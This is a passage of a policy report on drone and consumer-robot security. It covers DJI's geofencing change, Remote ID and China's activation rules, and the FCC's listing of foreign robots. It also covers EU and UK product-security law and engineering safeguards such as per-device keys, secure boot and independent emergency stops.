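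DJI gave several reasons in a follow-up article. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not made geofencing compulsory. American pilots could get official permission instantly through an automated system, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. These delays were most serious for emergency services. DJI's airport zones followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's maps, so pilots could get conflicting information about the same place.

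These were real drawbacks, but DJI could have addressed some of them without removing the blocks, for example by loading the FAA's maps and keeping the hard limits. DJI also says its geofencing was always an educational tool and never a means of enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of pilots waiting for an unlocking licence.

Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". He expected it to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes that drones under 250 grams also lost their geofencing, even though hobbyists' drones of that weight do not have to broadcast Remote ID.

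A few days before the American change, a DJI drone of this size hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, damaging its wing and putting it out of service while wildfires were burning. The drone's pilot, who had flown it to look at the fire damage and lost sight of it, later pleaded guilty to a federal offence. The old geofencing policy was still in force, so the new one cannot have caused the collision. The case is evidence that the old geofencing did not keep every drone out of closed airspace.

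DJI said in January 2025 that there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and the European change was at most a year old. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare the share of DJI flights that entered restricted areas before and after the change. No such comparison appears to be public.

The American authorities did not publicly object. The FAA told the news outlet Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing" (*China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*). DJI replied that Remote ID gives the authorities the tools they need.

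Europe has since become more interested in hard limits. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), the European Commission promises technical requirements for geofencing by 2027. The stated purpose is modest, to prevent "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas.

### The Remote ID rules

The American rule covers every drone that owners must register. The main exception is for drones of 250 grams or less flown only for recreation, but the same drone is covered if a wedding photographer uses it for work. Makers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, and operators had to comply from September 2023, although the FAA gave both extra time. Owners of older drones can add a broadcast module or fly at a site the FAA has approved for drones without Remote ID.

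The European Union also sets the threshold for Remote ID at 250 grams, but a draft from its aviation safety agency, EASA, would require Remote ID on all drones above 100 grams (DroneXL, 2026). These drones would not be able to take off until the owner had entered a valid operator number. Pilots of camera drones between 100 and 250 grams would also have to take a basic online theory course. The first changes could apply from mid-2028, and the full system not before 2031.

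A weight limit also affects what companies sell. Japan exempted drones under 200 grams, and in 2019 DJI released a 199-gram Mavic Mini there, with a smaller battery than the 249-gram model it sold elsewhere. If Europe lowers its limit to 100 grams, manufacturers may make drones that weigh just under that.

It is much harder to find out how many people comply. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that more than one million drones were registered with the FAA in December 2024, and the Commission counts over two million registered operators in the EU at the end of that year. These figures don't show the compliance rate, because they leave out people who never registered, and a registered drone may still fail to broadcast. The Commission writes of a "growing presence of unregistered drones" but does not estimate how many there are.

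### What police can do with the signal

An officer with a receiver can see at once where the drone is and, for most newer models, where its operator is standing. This may be enough for the officer to walk over and end the flight. Finding out who owned the drone took much longer when the GAO investigated. Police had to send the identification number to one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement liaison agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but a hobby drone's battery lasts about half an hour, so the flight could be over before police knew who owned the drone.

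All seven law enforcement agencies that the GAO interviewed about relying on a liaison agent said it would significantly delay their response. One big-city police department had expected direct access to drone owners' details but found it had none. State and local agencies knew little about Remote ID in general, and some that saw a use for it did not know how to start. The GAO warns that its interviews were not a representative sample, but the delay came from the FAA's procedure and would have affected every department.

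The GAO had closed two of its four recommendations by May 2026, according to its online record. The FAA has built a system that gives authorised users direct access to registration data, and parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. The FAA also demonstrated an application for police at a conference in Virginia in March 2026. The GAO closed its recommendation on support for local police on the basis of this demonstration, which does not show that officers around the country now use the application.

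The other two recommendations are still open. Homeland Security expected to finish its own Remote ID app by the end of August 2025, but the GAO has not recorded that it did. The last recommendation concerns networked data, which would let authorities follow drones over the internet without a receiver nearby. The FAA proposed a network requirement in 2019 but dropped it because of practical difficulties. It now says its rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight will show a way forward. The final rule is due on 7 December 2026, according to the drone industry news site DRONELIFE.

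### Careless, reckless and determined flyers

Geofencing most helps careless flyers who do not realise that an area is closed, because it works even if they have not read the rules. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston and now faces charges for allegedly flying too close to a World Cup event. If that account is right, a clear warning might have been enough to stop him, provided the drone's map included the temporary restriction.

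Reckless flyers know about the restriction or don't bother to check, and they expect to get away with it. They can dismiss a warning but not a hard block, so DJI's change probably matters most for this group. Remote ID may deter them if they believe someone will trace and penalize them. AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*, an alert from an association of airport managers, describes a quick settlement that the FAA now offers to first-time violators. Pilots who admit a minor violation get a reduced penalty, and the short-staffed agency can handle more cases. The settlement doesn't cover flights in temporarily closed airspace.

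Determined attackers choose equipment that suits the attack. Armed groups in Colombia that have started making their own drones have no reason to include geofencing or Remote ID. The Islamic State used shop-bought drones, but it is unclear how much DJI's geofencing of Iraq and Syria hindered it.

Built-in limits are likely to work best against attackers with the least skill and patience. If someone acts on impulse with an ordinary drone from a shop, geofencing may block the flight, or Remote ID may broadcast an identity that police can trace. There are no good figures on how many attackers fit this description.

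### Does less innocent traffic expose hostile flights?

DroneXL argues that the European draft misses its target. The proposal gained support after drone sightings closed airports in Munich, Copenhagen, Oslo and Belgium in late 2025, but DroneXL says many of these sightings were really aircraft or stars. It also argues that a hostile state's drone operator would never register, so the rule would mainly produce a list of law-abiding hobbyists. DroneXL adds that Britain, which lowered its own threshold to 100 grams in January 2026, is not measurably safer, but DroneXL gives no measurements and was writing less than six months after the change.

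Supporters reply that such a list helps the authorities rule out innocent flights. The Commission wants to "distinguish friends from foes" so that security staff can concentrate on the drones they cannot explain. Justice Department officials made the same point to the GAO. A paper from EU member states, published by the Council of the European Union, recommends adding the operator's registration number to the Remote ID message for this purpose.

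The strength of this reply depends on how many innocent flyers comply. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a power station in a year, and one of them is hostile and sends no valid identity. If nobody broadcasts, each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the hostile one. If 80% of the innocent drones identify themselves, about 200 remain unidentified along with the hostile one, so the chance for each is 1 in 201. If 99% identify themselves, the chance is 1 in 11. These numbers are invented, but they show that guards would still face mostly false alarms unless compliance was very high. This is a reason to include light drones, because there are so many of them, and to keep registration simple, since every honest person who gives up on it adds to the unidentified flights.

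A Remote ID receiver cannot detect a drone that broadcasts nothing, so the guards also need radar, cameras or microphones. UAV DACH, a European drone industry association, says current identification systems cannot provide a complete real-time picture of low airspace.

Police also need the authority and training to stop a dangerous drone. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a US rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 allows trained state and local police to detect, track, disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat. By that month, staff from only 46 agencies had received the training needed to stop a drone. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) blame this partly on the use of a single training centre, in Huntsville, Alabama. They write for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members want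 more protection for their sites.

The FAA has also proposed restricted zones around critical sites, which would help only if guards can tell permitted flights from others. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* describes a standard zone, open to operators who have already met strict safety and security standards, and a special zone, where every operator needs advance approval. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, permitted drones in the standard zone would have to broadcast Remote ID, notify the site and cross the zone as quickly as practicable.

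### Checks at purchase and activation

China has gone furthest in linking each drone to a person. Under two national standards in force since 1 May 2026, a new drone must be unable to fly until its owner has activated it under their real name, and it must transmit its identity, position and speed from the moment it is switched on. Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025) reports that owners must submit proof of identity, the drone's model and serial number, and its intended use. DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024), a guide for software developers, describes an earlier limit of this kind, under which drones bought and activated in mainland China since January 2024 cannot take off normally without registration.

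The standards also require protection against tampering with the identification system, according to Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones*. From January 2027, a further standard will require every drone to carry a unique product code on its body and in its broadcasts.

Older drones are a problem for any remote identification system. Caixin Global (2025) reports that owners in China have 12 months to register them and 36 months to add the identification equipment, with fines of up to 20,000 yuan (roughly $2,800). Until May 2029, a drone in China that broadcasts no identification may be an older one that doesn't yet have the equipment. Stricter rules apply to second-hand sales, because a register soon goes out of date if drones change hands privately.

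An activation check is harder to ignore than a written rule, and it could discourage someone who wants to use a shop-bought drone anonymously. But it does not reveal what the buyer intends, and a buyer who gives truthful information can still misuse the drone later. It also has no effect on drones that armed groups build themselves. No published figures yet show whether the Chinese system has reduced dangerous flights.

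These measures burden everyone who flies legally. KrASIA's *China's tighter drone rules usher in industry adjustment period* reports that pilots must file flight plans for core controlled airspace and that unauthorised flights can lead to fines, detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. A government that receives every drone's position in real time also learns who is filming and where.

That matters to journalists because a restriction may be unlawful. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined press photographers and civil liberties groups in asking a federal appeals court to strike down an FAA flight restriction. Writing for the EFF, Cope (2026) argues in *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* that the restriction made it a crime to record immigration agents and violated the First Amendment. When a restriction exists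 only in law, a journalist can fly anyway and defend the decision in court. If drones enforced it automatically, nobody could use one to film the agents while the court considered the case.

Hard limits create a similar problem for aid workers. A geofence over a war zone applies equally to fighters and to people mapping flood damage, and an aid team may not be able to wait days for a manufacturer to unlock its drone. Slow rules are another problem. Greenwood argues that drone technology in conflicts changes so fast that even reviewing civilian protection strategies twice a year is no longer enough. The European draft, by contrast, would not apply in full until at least 2031.

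Remote ID can also put legitimate users at risk, because anyone with a receiver can learn where the operator is standing. This could lead to an argument with a neighbour in a park, or to an attack on a reporter or an aid team working near an armed group. The GAO says American operators may in future be able to broadcast a temporary session number instead of the drone's serial number. This would make it harder for strangers to follow one drone from flight to flight, but it would not hide the operator's position.

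## Import bans and product-security law

China's activation rules link a drone to its buyer. Governments can also act before the sale by deciding which machines shops may sell. The United States now judges robots mainly by their place of manufacture, while the European Union considers how they are built, including their software and the servers that support them.

### The American listing of foreign robots

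Nearly every electronic device emits radio energy, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, must authorise it before anyone can import or sell it. The FCC cannot authorise new models of equipment on its Covered List, which names equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list. The day before, a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it the necessary finding, called a National Security Determination. The FCC has to act on such a finding and does not reconsider it.

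Unlike early entries on the list, which named companies such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, the robot entry names no company and applies equally to machines from Sweden, Japan and China.

According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the entry covers mobile ground robots that work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds, with any dock included. The robot must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote commands. Bluetooth meets the connection requirement. An FCC spokesperson confirmed that robot vacuums are covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, and the agency's guidance also includes robot mowers. In August the FCC said that automated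 guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may also be covered (Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*).

The six exclusions are connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones (which have their own entry), underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Coverage therefore depends more on mobility and data than on the power to injure. For example, it includes a slow robot vacuum but not a powerful industrial arm. A powered exoskeleton is probably not covered either, because it moves with its wearer rather than at a distance from an operator.

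The definition of "foreign-produced" comes from the rules on federal purchasing. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot falls outside the entry only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley and Crowell & Moring say the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, while K&L Gates gives 70%. Parts from allied countries count as foreign.

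### The evidence behind the ban

According to K&L Gates, the determination cites three incidents: a flaw that exposed thousands of household robots in early 2026, evidently the one in DJI's Romo; UniPwn; and the Go1's undocumented remote-access service. Outside researchers found all three security failures. Nobody is known to have used them against an owner, and none injured anyone.

The details are also weaker than the summary suggests. The determination warns of a possible "humanoid botnet", but no published test of UniPwn supports this. Hardly any Go1s were still using the remote-access service when researchers found it. K&L Gates says up to 7,000 of the household robots were in American homes, but the exposed Romos were spread over many countries. Yarbo's mower is a stronger example of physical danger than any of these three, but it is not included.

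### Old models, new models and repairs

The ban applies only to new models. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, shops can keep importing and selling models the agency has already authorised, and owners can keep using theirs. The ban does not affect sales to the federal government, though other purchasing rules may apply. A model still awaiting authorisation on 28 July is not exempt, even if its maker had already produced a large stock.

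The listing could have stopped makers from patching existing robots. Under rules in force since December 2025, a maker cannot make even minor changes to a product once it is on the Covered List, and a security patch can count as a change. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the day of the listing, suspends this rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. Without the waiver, Unitree might have been unable to offer American owners the G1 EDU firmware it released on 1 September. The FCC has already extended a similar waiver for drones by two years, so it may well do the same for robots. If it does not, makers could be barred from patching robots that still work.

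The waiver does not cover hardware changes, which is a serious drawback because fixing some flaws requires new hardware. Unitree has said that it can fix the G1's unprotected radio remote only in its next generation of machines, but the listing bars new models. American buyers could keep buying the flawed version while buyers elsewhere get the repaired one.

The FCC can make exceptions. In October 2026 it granted the first permission to change the hardware of an already authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This is probably the waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots reported in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

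### Getting a new foreign robot approved

A maker that can't meet the 65% test can apply for a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Sidley reports that applications close on 1 January 2028. Each application must include a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. The maker must then report its progress every quarter.

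The first approvals came on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the listing, for four robot mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. They apply only to those four products, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). The department found that the mowers pose no unacceptable risk to national security or to people's safety. Descriptions of the process focus on ownership, supply chains and factory plans. They mention no test like Makris's on Yarbo's servers, so an approval is not proof that a stranger cannot drive the mower.

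### The earlier listing of drones

The FCC first used this approach on drones. It added all foreign-produced drones and their critical components to its Covered List on 22 December 2025 and had revised the entry four times by the end of July. In January it exempted drones on the Pentagon's list of cleared models and those that met the domestic content test. Both exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, according to JD Supra's *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List* (2026), but the FCC has since extended them to 1 January 2028. In June it removed toy drones from the Covered List.

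DJI and its Chinese rival Autel are in a worse position than other makers. The ban would apply to their drones even if they moved production to the United States, according to another Wiley alert, *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*.

Drone models with existing authorisation can stay on sale for now, but in July the FCC proposed to stop the import and sale of some of them, including drones it calls "military grade" (Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026)). It had already stopped the import and sale of older listed equipment in June, so existing robots may also lose their protection.

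The listing would not have hindered the attacks in Mosul or Colombia, where armed groups bought drones through other markets or built their own. Someone in the United States can still misuse a hobby drone that is already on sale.

### The supply-chain argument

The government gives two reasons for the robot listing: a foreign power could misuse connected robots, and the country could become dependent on foreign suppliers. Adam Chan, national security counsel to the FCC's chairman, defends both in ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026). He argues that ending a dependency is cheapest while an industry is young, and that a company relying on foreign robots could suddenly be cut off. He also prefers a "simple and stupid" rule, because companies named on a list can reappear under new names.

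The supply of humanoid robots depends heavily on Chinese companies, which accounted for about 85% of deployments in 2025, according to an estimate by the bank Barclays reported in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Of roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped that year, Unitree and its Chinese competitor AgiBot each supplied more than 5,000. American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

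There is also a good security argument for considering where a robot comes from. The maker controls the servers and the signing keys, so a government that can force it to cooperate could take over a whole fleet without finding a flaw. No laboratory test before sale can rule this out. Keeping such a maker's new models out of the country limits how many machines could be misused this way.

But the FCC's test is poorly suited to this danger. It depends on where a product is made and what its parts cost, not on who designed the software or runs the servers. Chan himself says the rule would not stop Unitree from building robots in an American factory. A robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts could pass the test and still take commands from a server in Shenzhen, while a mower from an allied country needs special permission. Since 13 October the FCC has refused to authorise products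 with certain components from companies named on the list, but the list does not name Unitree.

The listing also sets no security standard for American products. The Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, had the same kinds of flaws as the Chinese robots. Yarbo's missing ownership check was an ordinary programming mistake that a developer in any country could make.

*Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals the FCC is considering to require full certification for robots and drones made in the United States and to have makers disclose what software and hardware their products contain. Certification was designed to check radio emissions, so requiring it would improve security only if the FCC added security requirements. The agency is also preparing the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary cybersecurity label for smart-home products.

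Another proposal could make robots less secure. K&L Gates reports that the FCC wants to cut the number of foreign robots a company can import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Outside researchers found most of the known flaws by buying robots and taking them apart. Forty robots are enough for one security team, but the lower limit would make it harder to supply universities and small laboratories with new models.

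### Court cases and the market

DJI has challenged the drone listing at the FCC and in a federal appeals court in California, according to McNabb (2026), *DJI Seeks Court Review as FCC Covered List Expansion Reshapes U.S. Drone*. The dispute has so far been about procedure. An FCC bureau made the decision, and a company normally has to take such a decision to the full Commission before a court will hear the case, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026). In an April filing, DJI (2026) argued that the order was already final and asked the court to put the case on hold. No ruling appears to be public. A different court ruled in August on DJI's place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, but DRONELIFE notes that the ruling left the FCC's restrictions in force. No lawsuit against the robot listing appears to be public.

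It is too early to measure the ban's effect on the market, partly because existing models are still on sale. Roborock, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, launched a new flagship model in the United States this autumn, presumably with an authorisation obtained before the ban. Shortages and price rises are more likely once models authorised before the ban are out of date.

The forecasts come mostly from interested parties. The Disruptive Competition Project, run by a technology industry association, estimates that the FCC's place-of-manufacture restrictions will cost about $4.4 billion over five years, a figure that covers more than robots. Chan says companies have invested over $5 billion in drones since the drone listing, but some of them might have done so anyway because of military demand. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar told the Associated Press that the robot ban protects American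 developers from price competition and will do little to slow China's industry.

Critics go further and call the policy "market protectionism", according to trade magazine IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. China's commerce ministry calls it discrimination. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* supports the policy, but argues that covering all foreign production suggests officials "had industrial policy in mind". The requirement to promise factories and jobs supports that reading. Building an American robot industry may be a sensible aim, but it should be judged by whether the industry appears, not counted as protection against hackers.

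### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device, whoever makes them. Under the adopted text, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then sell products that have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable flaws. They must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Makers that breach the core requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

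The Act also covers a maker's servers if the product needs them for one of its functions. Without that provision, it would not cover faults like the missing ownership checks at Yarbo and DJI.

| Fault or attack | Duty under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| Server does not check who owns the robot (Yarbo, Romo) | Protection against unauthorised access |
| Every robot has the same password or keys (Yarbo, UniPwn) | Secure default settings and access control |
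| Undocumented remote-access service (Go1) | As few openings for attack as possible |
| Maker refuses reports from researchers (Hypershell) | A contact address and a policy for handling reports |
| Owner arms a hobby drone (Colombia) | None |
| Explosives hidden in pagers | None that a front company would obey |

One set of the Act's duties has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. They must also tell affected users. These duties cover products that were on sale before the Act, including robots already in people's homes.

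What Makris and Azdoufal found would not have triggered the reporting duty, because a researcher's discovery is not malicious exploitation. If the intruders who attacked Ecovacs owners got past the camera's PIN through the flaw that researchers had demonstrated months earlier, a similar attack today would probably have to be reported. The unidentified computer on Hookii's message broker might also qualify, but only if the company investigated and found an intruder.

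The main EU duties do not apply to a robot sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later, so old machines stay in use, as they do in the United States. But the EU applies its rules to each unit, while the FCC applies its rules to the model, so a maker cannot keep selling an insecure design in Europe after the deadline because it launched that design in 2025.

Enforcement is the weak point, because makers of most consumer robots will be able to assess their own products. Outside certification did not reveal the Romo's flaw, so a maker's own declaration deserves even less trust. The law's effect will depend largely on whether national authorities run their own tests of robots and the servers behind them, and act on the results.

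### Rules for radio equipment and machinery

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive has included cybersecurity requirements since 1 August 2025, a year later than first planned. Makers of internet-connected devices have to protect networks, personal data and payments. These requirements were in force when DJI began selling the Romo in Europe that autumn, but they apply to the device, so they did not prevent a flaw on DJI's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to replace them.

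The Machinery Regulation deals more directly with injury. It is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 (officially corrected from 14 January). Makers will have to design control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Machines will also have to keep evidence of interference with safety-critical software, which would help investigators tell an attack from a malfunction.

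The regulation covers robot mowers but generally not robot vacuums, because household appliances fall under other laws. It therefore separates the two machines by their power to injure, which the FCC's definition and a basic severity score do not do. It also requires an emergency stop to work at all times. Makris says a remote command can release the stop button on Yarbo's mower, and a new mower built that way would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

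### Britain's ban on shared default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, makers of connected consumer products sold in the UK have had to give each device its own password or let the owner set one. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The password rule targets faults like Yarbo's shared root password. It does not cover cryptographic keys, so it would not have stopped UniPwn, and it does not require a server to check who owns a robot.

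### Limits on arming robots

None of these product laws controls what an owner attaches to a robot. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics (the American maker of the robot dog Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their advanced mobile robots or help others to do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence and policing.

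The pledge is voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it and no outside inspection. Ghost Robotics did not sign, and a year before the pledge a rifle-carrying version of its Vision 60 had appeared at a US Army trade show. Signing also gives a company little control over machines it has already sold. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers in Cambodia displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that closely resembled Unitree's, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. In 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of companies with ties to the Chinese armed forces, which the Chinese government disputes. Since 2024 the American company Throwflame has sold a flamethrower-carrying robot dog apparently built on a Unitree machine.

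American law is clearer about armed drones than about armed ground robots. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Several states have their own bans, and in Wisconsin operating a weaponised drone is a felony. These laws cover only aircraft, so they do not apply to ground robots such as robot dogs.

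A bill in Massachusetts would close that gap. It would ban making, selling or using a robot or drone with a mounted weapon, with exceptions for the armed forces and their contractors, among others. Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union both supported it. Legislators introduced the bill in 2023 and filed it again in 2025 after it failed to pass in the first session. It had not become law by the end of 2025. Injuring someone with an armed robot is already a crime everywhere in the United States, so the bill would mainly let police and prosecutors act before anyone is hurt.

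## Which hardware and firmware safeguards would have helped in each case

Product law can require makers to keep strangers out of a robot, but engineers still have to choose how. Ordinary login and permission checks would have prevented most of the known takeovers. These checks would not have helped against the drone attacks and the exploding pagers, the cases in which people died, because those attackers owned the devices or had supplied them.

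Some safeguards control who can give a robot commands and what software it runs. Others limit how badly its motors and blades can injure a person, whoever is in control.

### Credentials and ownership checks

At the factory, a maker can give each robot its own digital certificate and secret key. Someone who extracts the key from one robot then can't use it to access the others, and the maker can cancel that key without affecting other owners. Yarbo gives both reasons for replacing its shared credentials. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has a separate key for each robot, with Unitree's robots, whose credentials have given access to whole fleets. The comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so Spot may have weaknesses that nobody has reported.

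The main burden is administrative. The factory has to create and record a key for every unit, and the maker has to renew and cancel keys for as long as it supports the product.

Individual credentials are not enough if the server lets each one do too much. Shark's vacuums had device certificates, but some of those certificates also gave access to other customers' machines. CyberInsider (2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0, who owned two different models, extracted credentials from one and used them to run commands on the other. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State, who called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, so the company may have weakened the protection in a later change. Makers need to retest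 permissions whenever they change how they set up new machines.

An ownership check on the server closes this gap and requires little more than a routine database query. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that Shark could correct its permissions in the cloud, without a firmware update. But Shark made the repair only after tokay0 had published the findings on 13 July.

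Servers that control bladed machines need the same care. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports that some of the 14 flaws in Mammotion's services let an outsider take control of a mower remotely, and that outsiders could also collect data from about 337,000 customer accounts.

An ownership check cannot stop an intruder who has the owner's password, as the people who took over the Ecovacs vacuums probably did. To block such an intruder, the maker could require a one-time code whenever someone logs in from a new phone. The ownership check also covers only commands that pass through the maker's server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026) describes a version of Yarbo's firmware that accepted commands from any device on the same local network without a login. Owners can put a robot on a separate Wi-Fi network, but this would not fully isolate Hookii's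 mower. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it had its own mobile data connection, which bypassed the home network.

### Bluetooth setup and remote support

A new robot has no record of its owner, so it has to accept its first instructions from someone it can't identify. The usual solution is to make that person prove they are at the machine, for example by pressing a button that allows setup for two minutes or typing in a random code printed on the body. The phone and the robot then agree on a new encryption key, and the robot rejects other phones until someone resets it by hand.

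This requires a button or a label, plus some support calls from owners who lose the code. It would have blocked UniPwn and kept strangers' phones from controlling Hypershell's exoskeleton and HOBOT's window cleaner. However, the code has to stay with the owner, unlike the G1 EDU's Bluetooth key, which Unitree's server gave to any account holder. A programming error in the robot software that reads setup messages can also let an attacker in before the robot checks anything.

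Remote support is easier to secure because the owner can leave it off. When something breaks, the owner starts a session, which ends automatically and leaves a record. Yarbo has promised to work this way. Kohlmann told Hollister that a setup script on the robot would not run until the owner started it, and that he expected customers to try sending a log file first. But this makes help slower, especially for someone who cannot get the app to work.

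Leaving remote support off would have prevented the exposure of the Go1, whose tunnel started without the owner's knowledge. On Yarbo's mowers, it would have closed the route to root access, but an outsider could still have driven them through the unprotected messaging system, which was a separate fault.

### Approved software and protected keys

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that Hypershell's updates carried a checksum instead of a signature, and that HOBOT's window cleaner also fetched its firmware over an unencrypted connection. Signing adds almost nothing to the cost of each robot, but the maker has to guard the signing key for the life of the product. If the maker loses the key, nobody can update the robots. A robot should also reject older signed versions, because they may contain flaws the maker has since fixed.

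Secure boot checks that the robot's software has a valid signature every time the robot starts. A small program stored permanently in the main chip verifies the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software verifies the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the robot stops or loads a clean copy.

The process needs a key that nobody can replace, so engineers keep it in a hardware root of trust. This is a protected area of the main chip, or a separate chip, that stores keys and uses them without releasing the secret ones. A separate chip costs around a dollar or less in large quantities, but designing the robot around it and loading keys securely at the factory usually cost more.

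These measures check where software came from but don't detect flaws in it. In UniPwn, Unitree's own setup program ran the attacker's instructions, so secure boot would not have detected the attack, though it could have made it harder for an intruder's changes to survive a restart. A protected chip might have kept tokay0 from copying the Shark certificate, but the certificate would still have had excessive permissions.

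Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want to go further and put a defensive AI agent on the robot. It would look for unusual connections, change exposed passwords and write its own repairs. They did not test such a system in their study of the three robots. The agent's repairs would conflict with secure boot because they would not carry the maker's signature. A maker that wants both would have to limit the agent to safe actions that the maker approved in advance, such as closing a connection.

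### Limits on motion that don't depend on the main computer

Anyone with root access can override limits in the main computer's software, so some limits have to be enforced elsewhere. Surve and colleagues recommend hard limits at the level that controls the motors.

The simplest safeguard is an emergency stop on its own circuit. Only someone at the machine should be able to release the stop, to prevent a remote release like the one Makris described on Yarbo's mower. Releasing it must not restart the motors.

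A stop button that cuts the power does not always end the danger. If someone had cut the power while the mower was on Hollister's chest, it would have stayed there until somebody moved it. Cutting the power to a legged robot makes it fall, possibly onto the person it was threatening. Sabouri notes that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot dog miss a step on stairs. A legged robot needs a controlled stop, in which it lowers itself before the power goes off, and the intruder must not be able to access the controller that lowers it.

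A handheld wireless stop would help people who cannot reach the robot. The robot should also stop if it loses the signal, since otherwise an attacker could disable the handheld stop by jamming the signal. With this design, anyone with a jammer can halt the robot, which is a nuisance but usually safer than leaving it out of control.

Speed and force limits need a second, simpler controller with its own sensors. It measures how fast the joints or wheels are moving and cuts the power if they exceed a fixed value, which the main computer cannot change. Speed matters a great deal because a moving body's energy is

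*E* = ½*mv*²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot dog moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of energy, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. At 1 metre per second it has 25 joules, a ninth as much.

A speed limit would not have helped much in Yarbo's case, where the danger came from the machine's weight and blades. A force limit on a humanoid's arms has a different drawback, because arms too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to carry the shopping. Makers can offer a gentle mode by default and a stronger one that someone has to switch on at the robot. They also have to pay for a second controller, duplicate sensors and testing.

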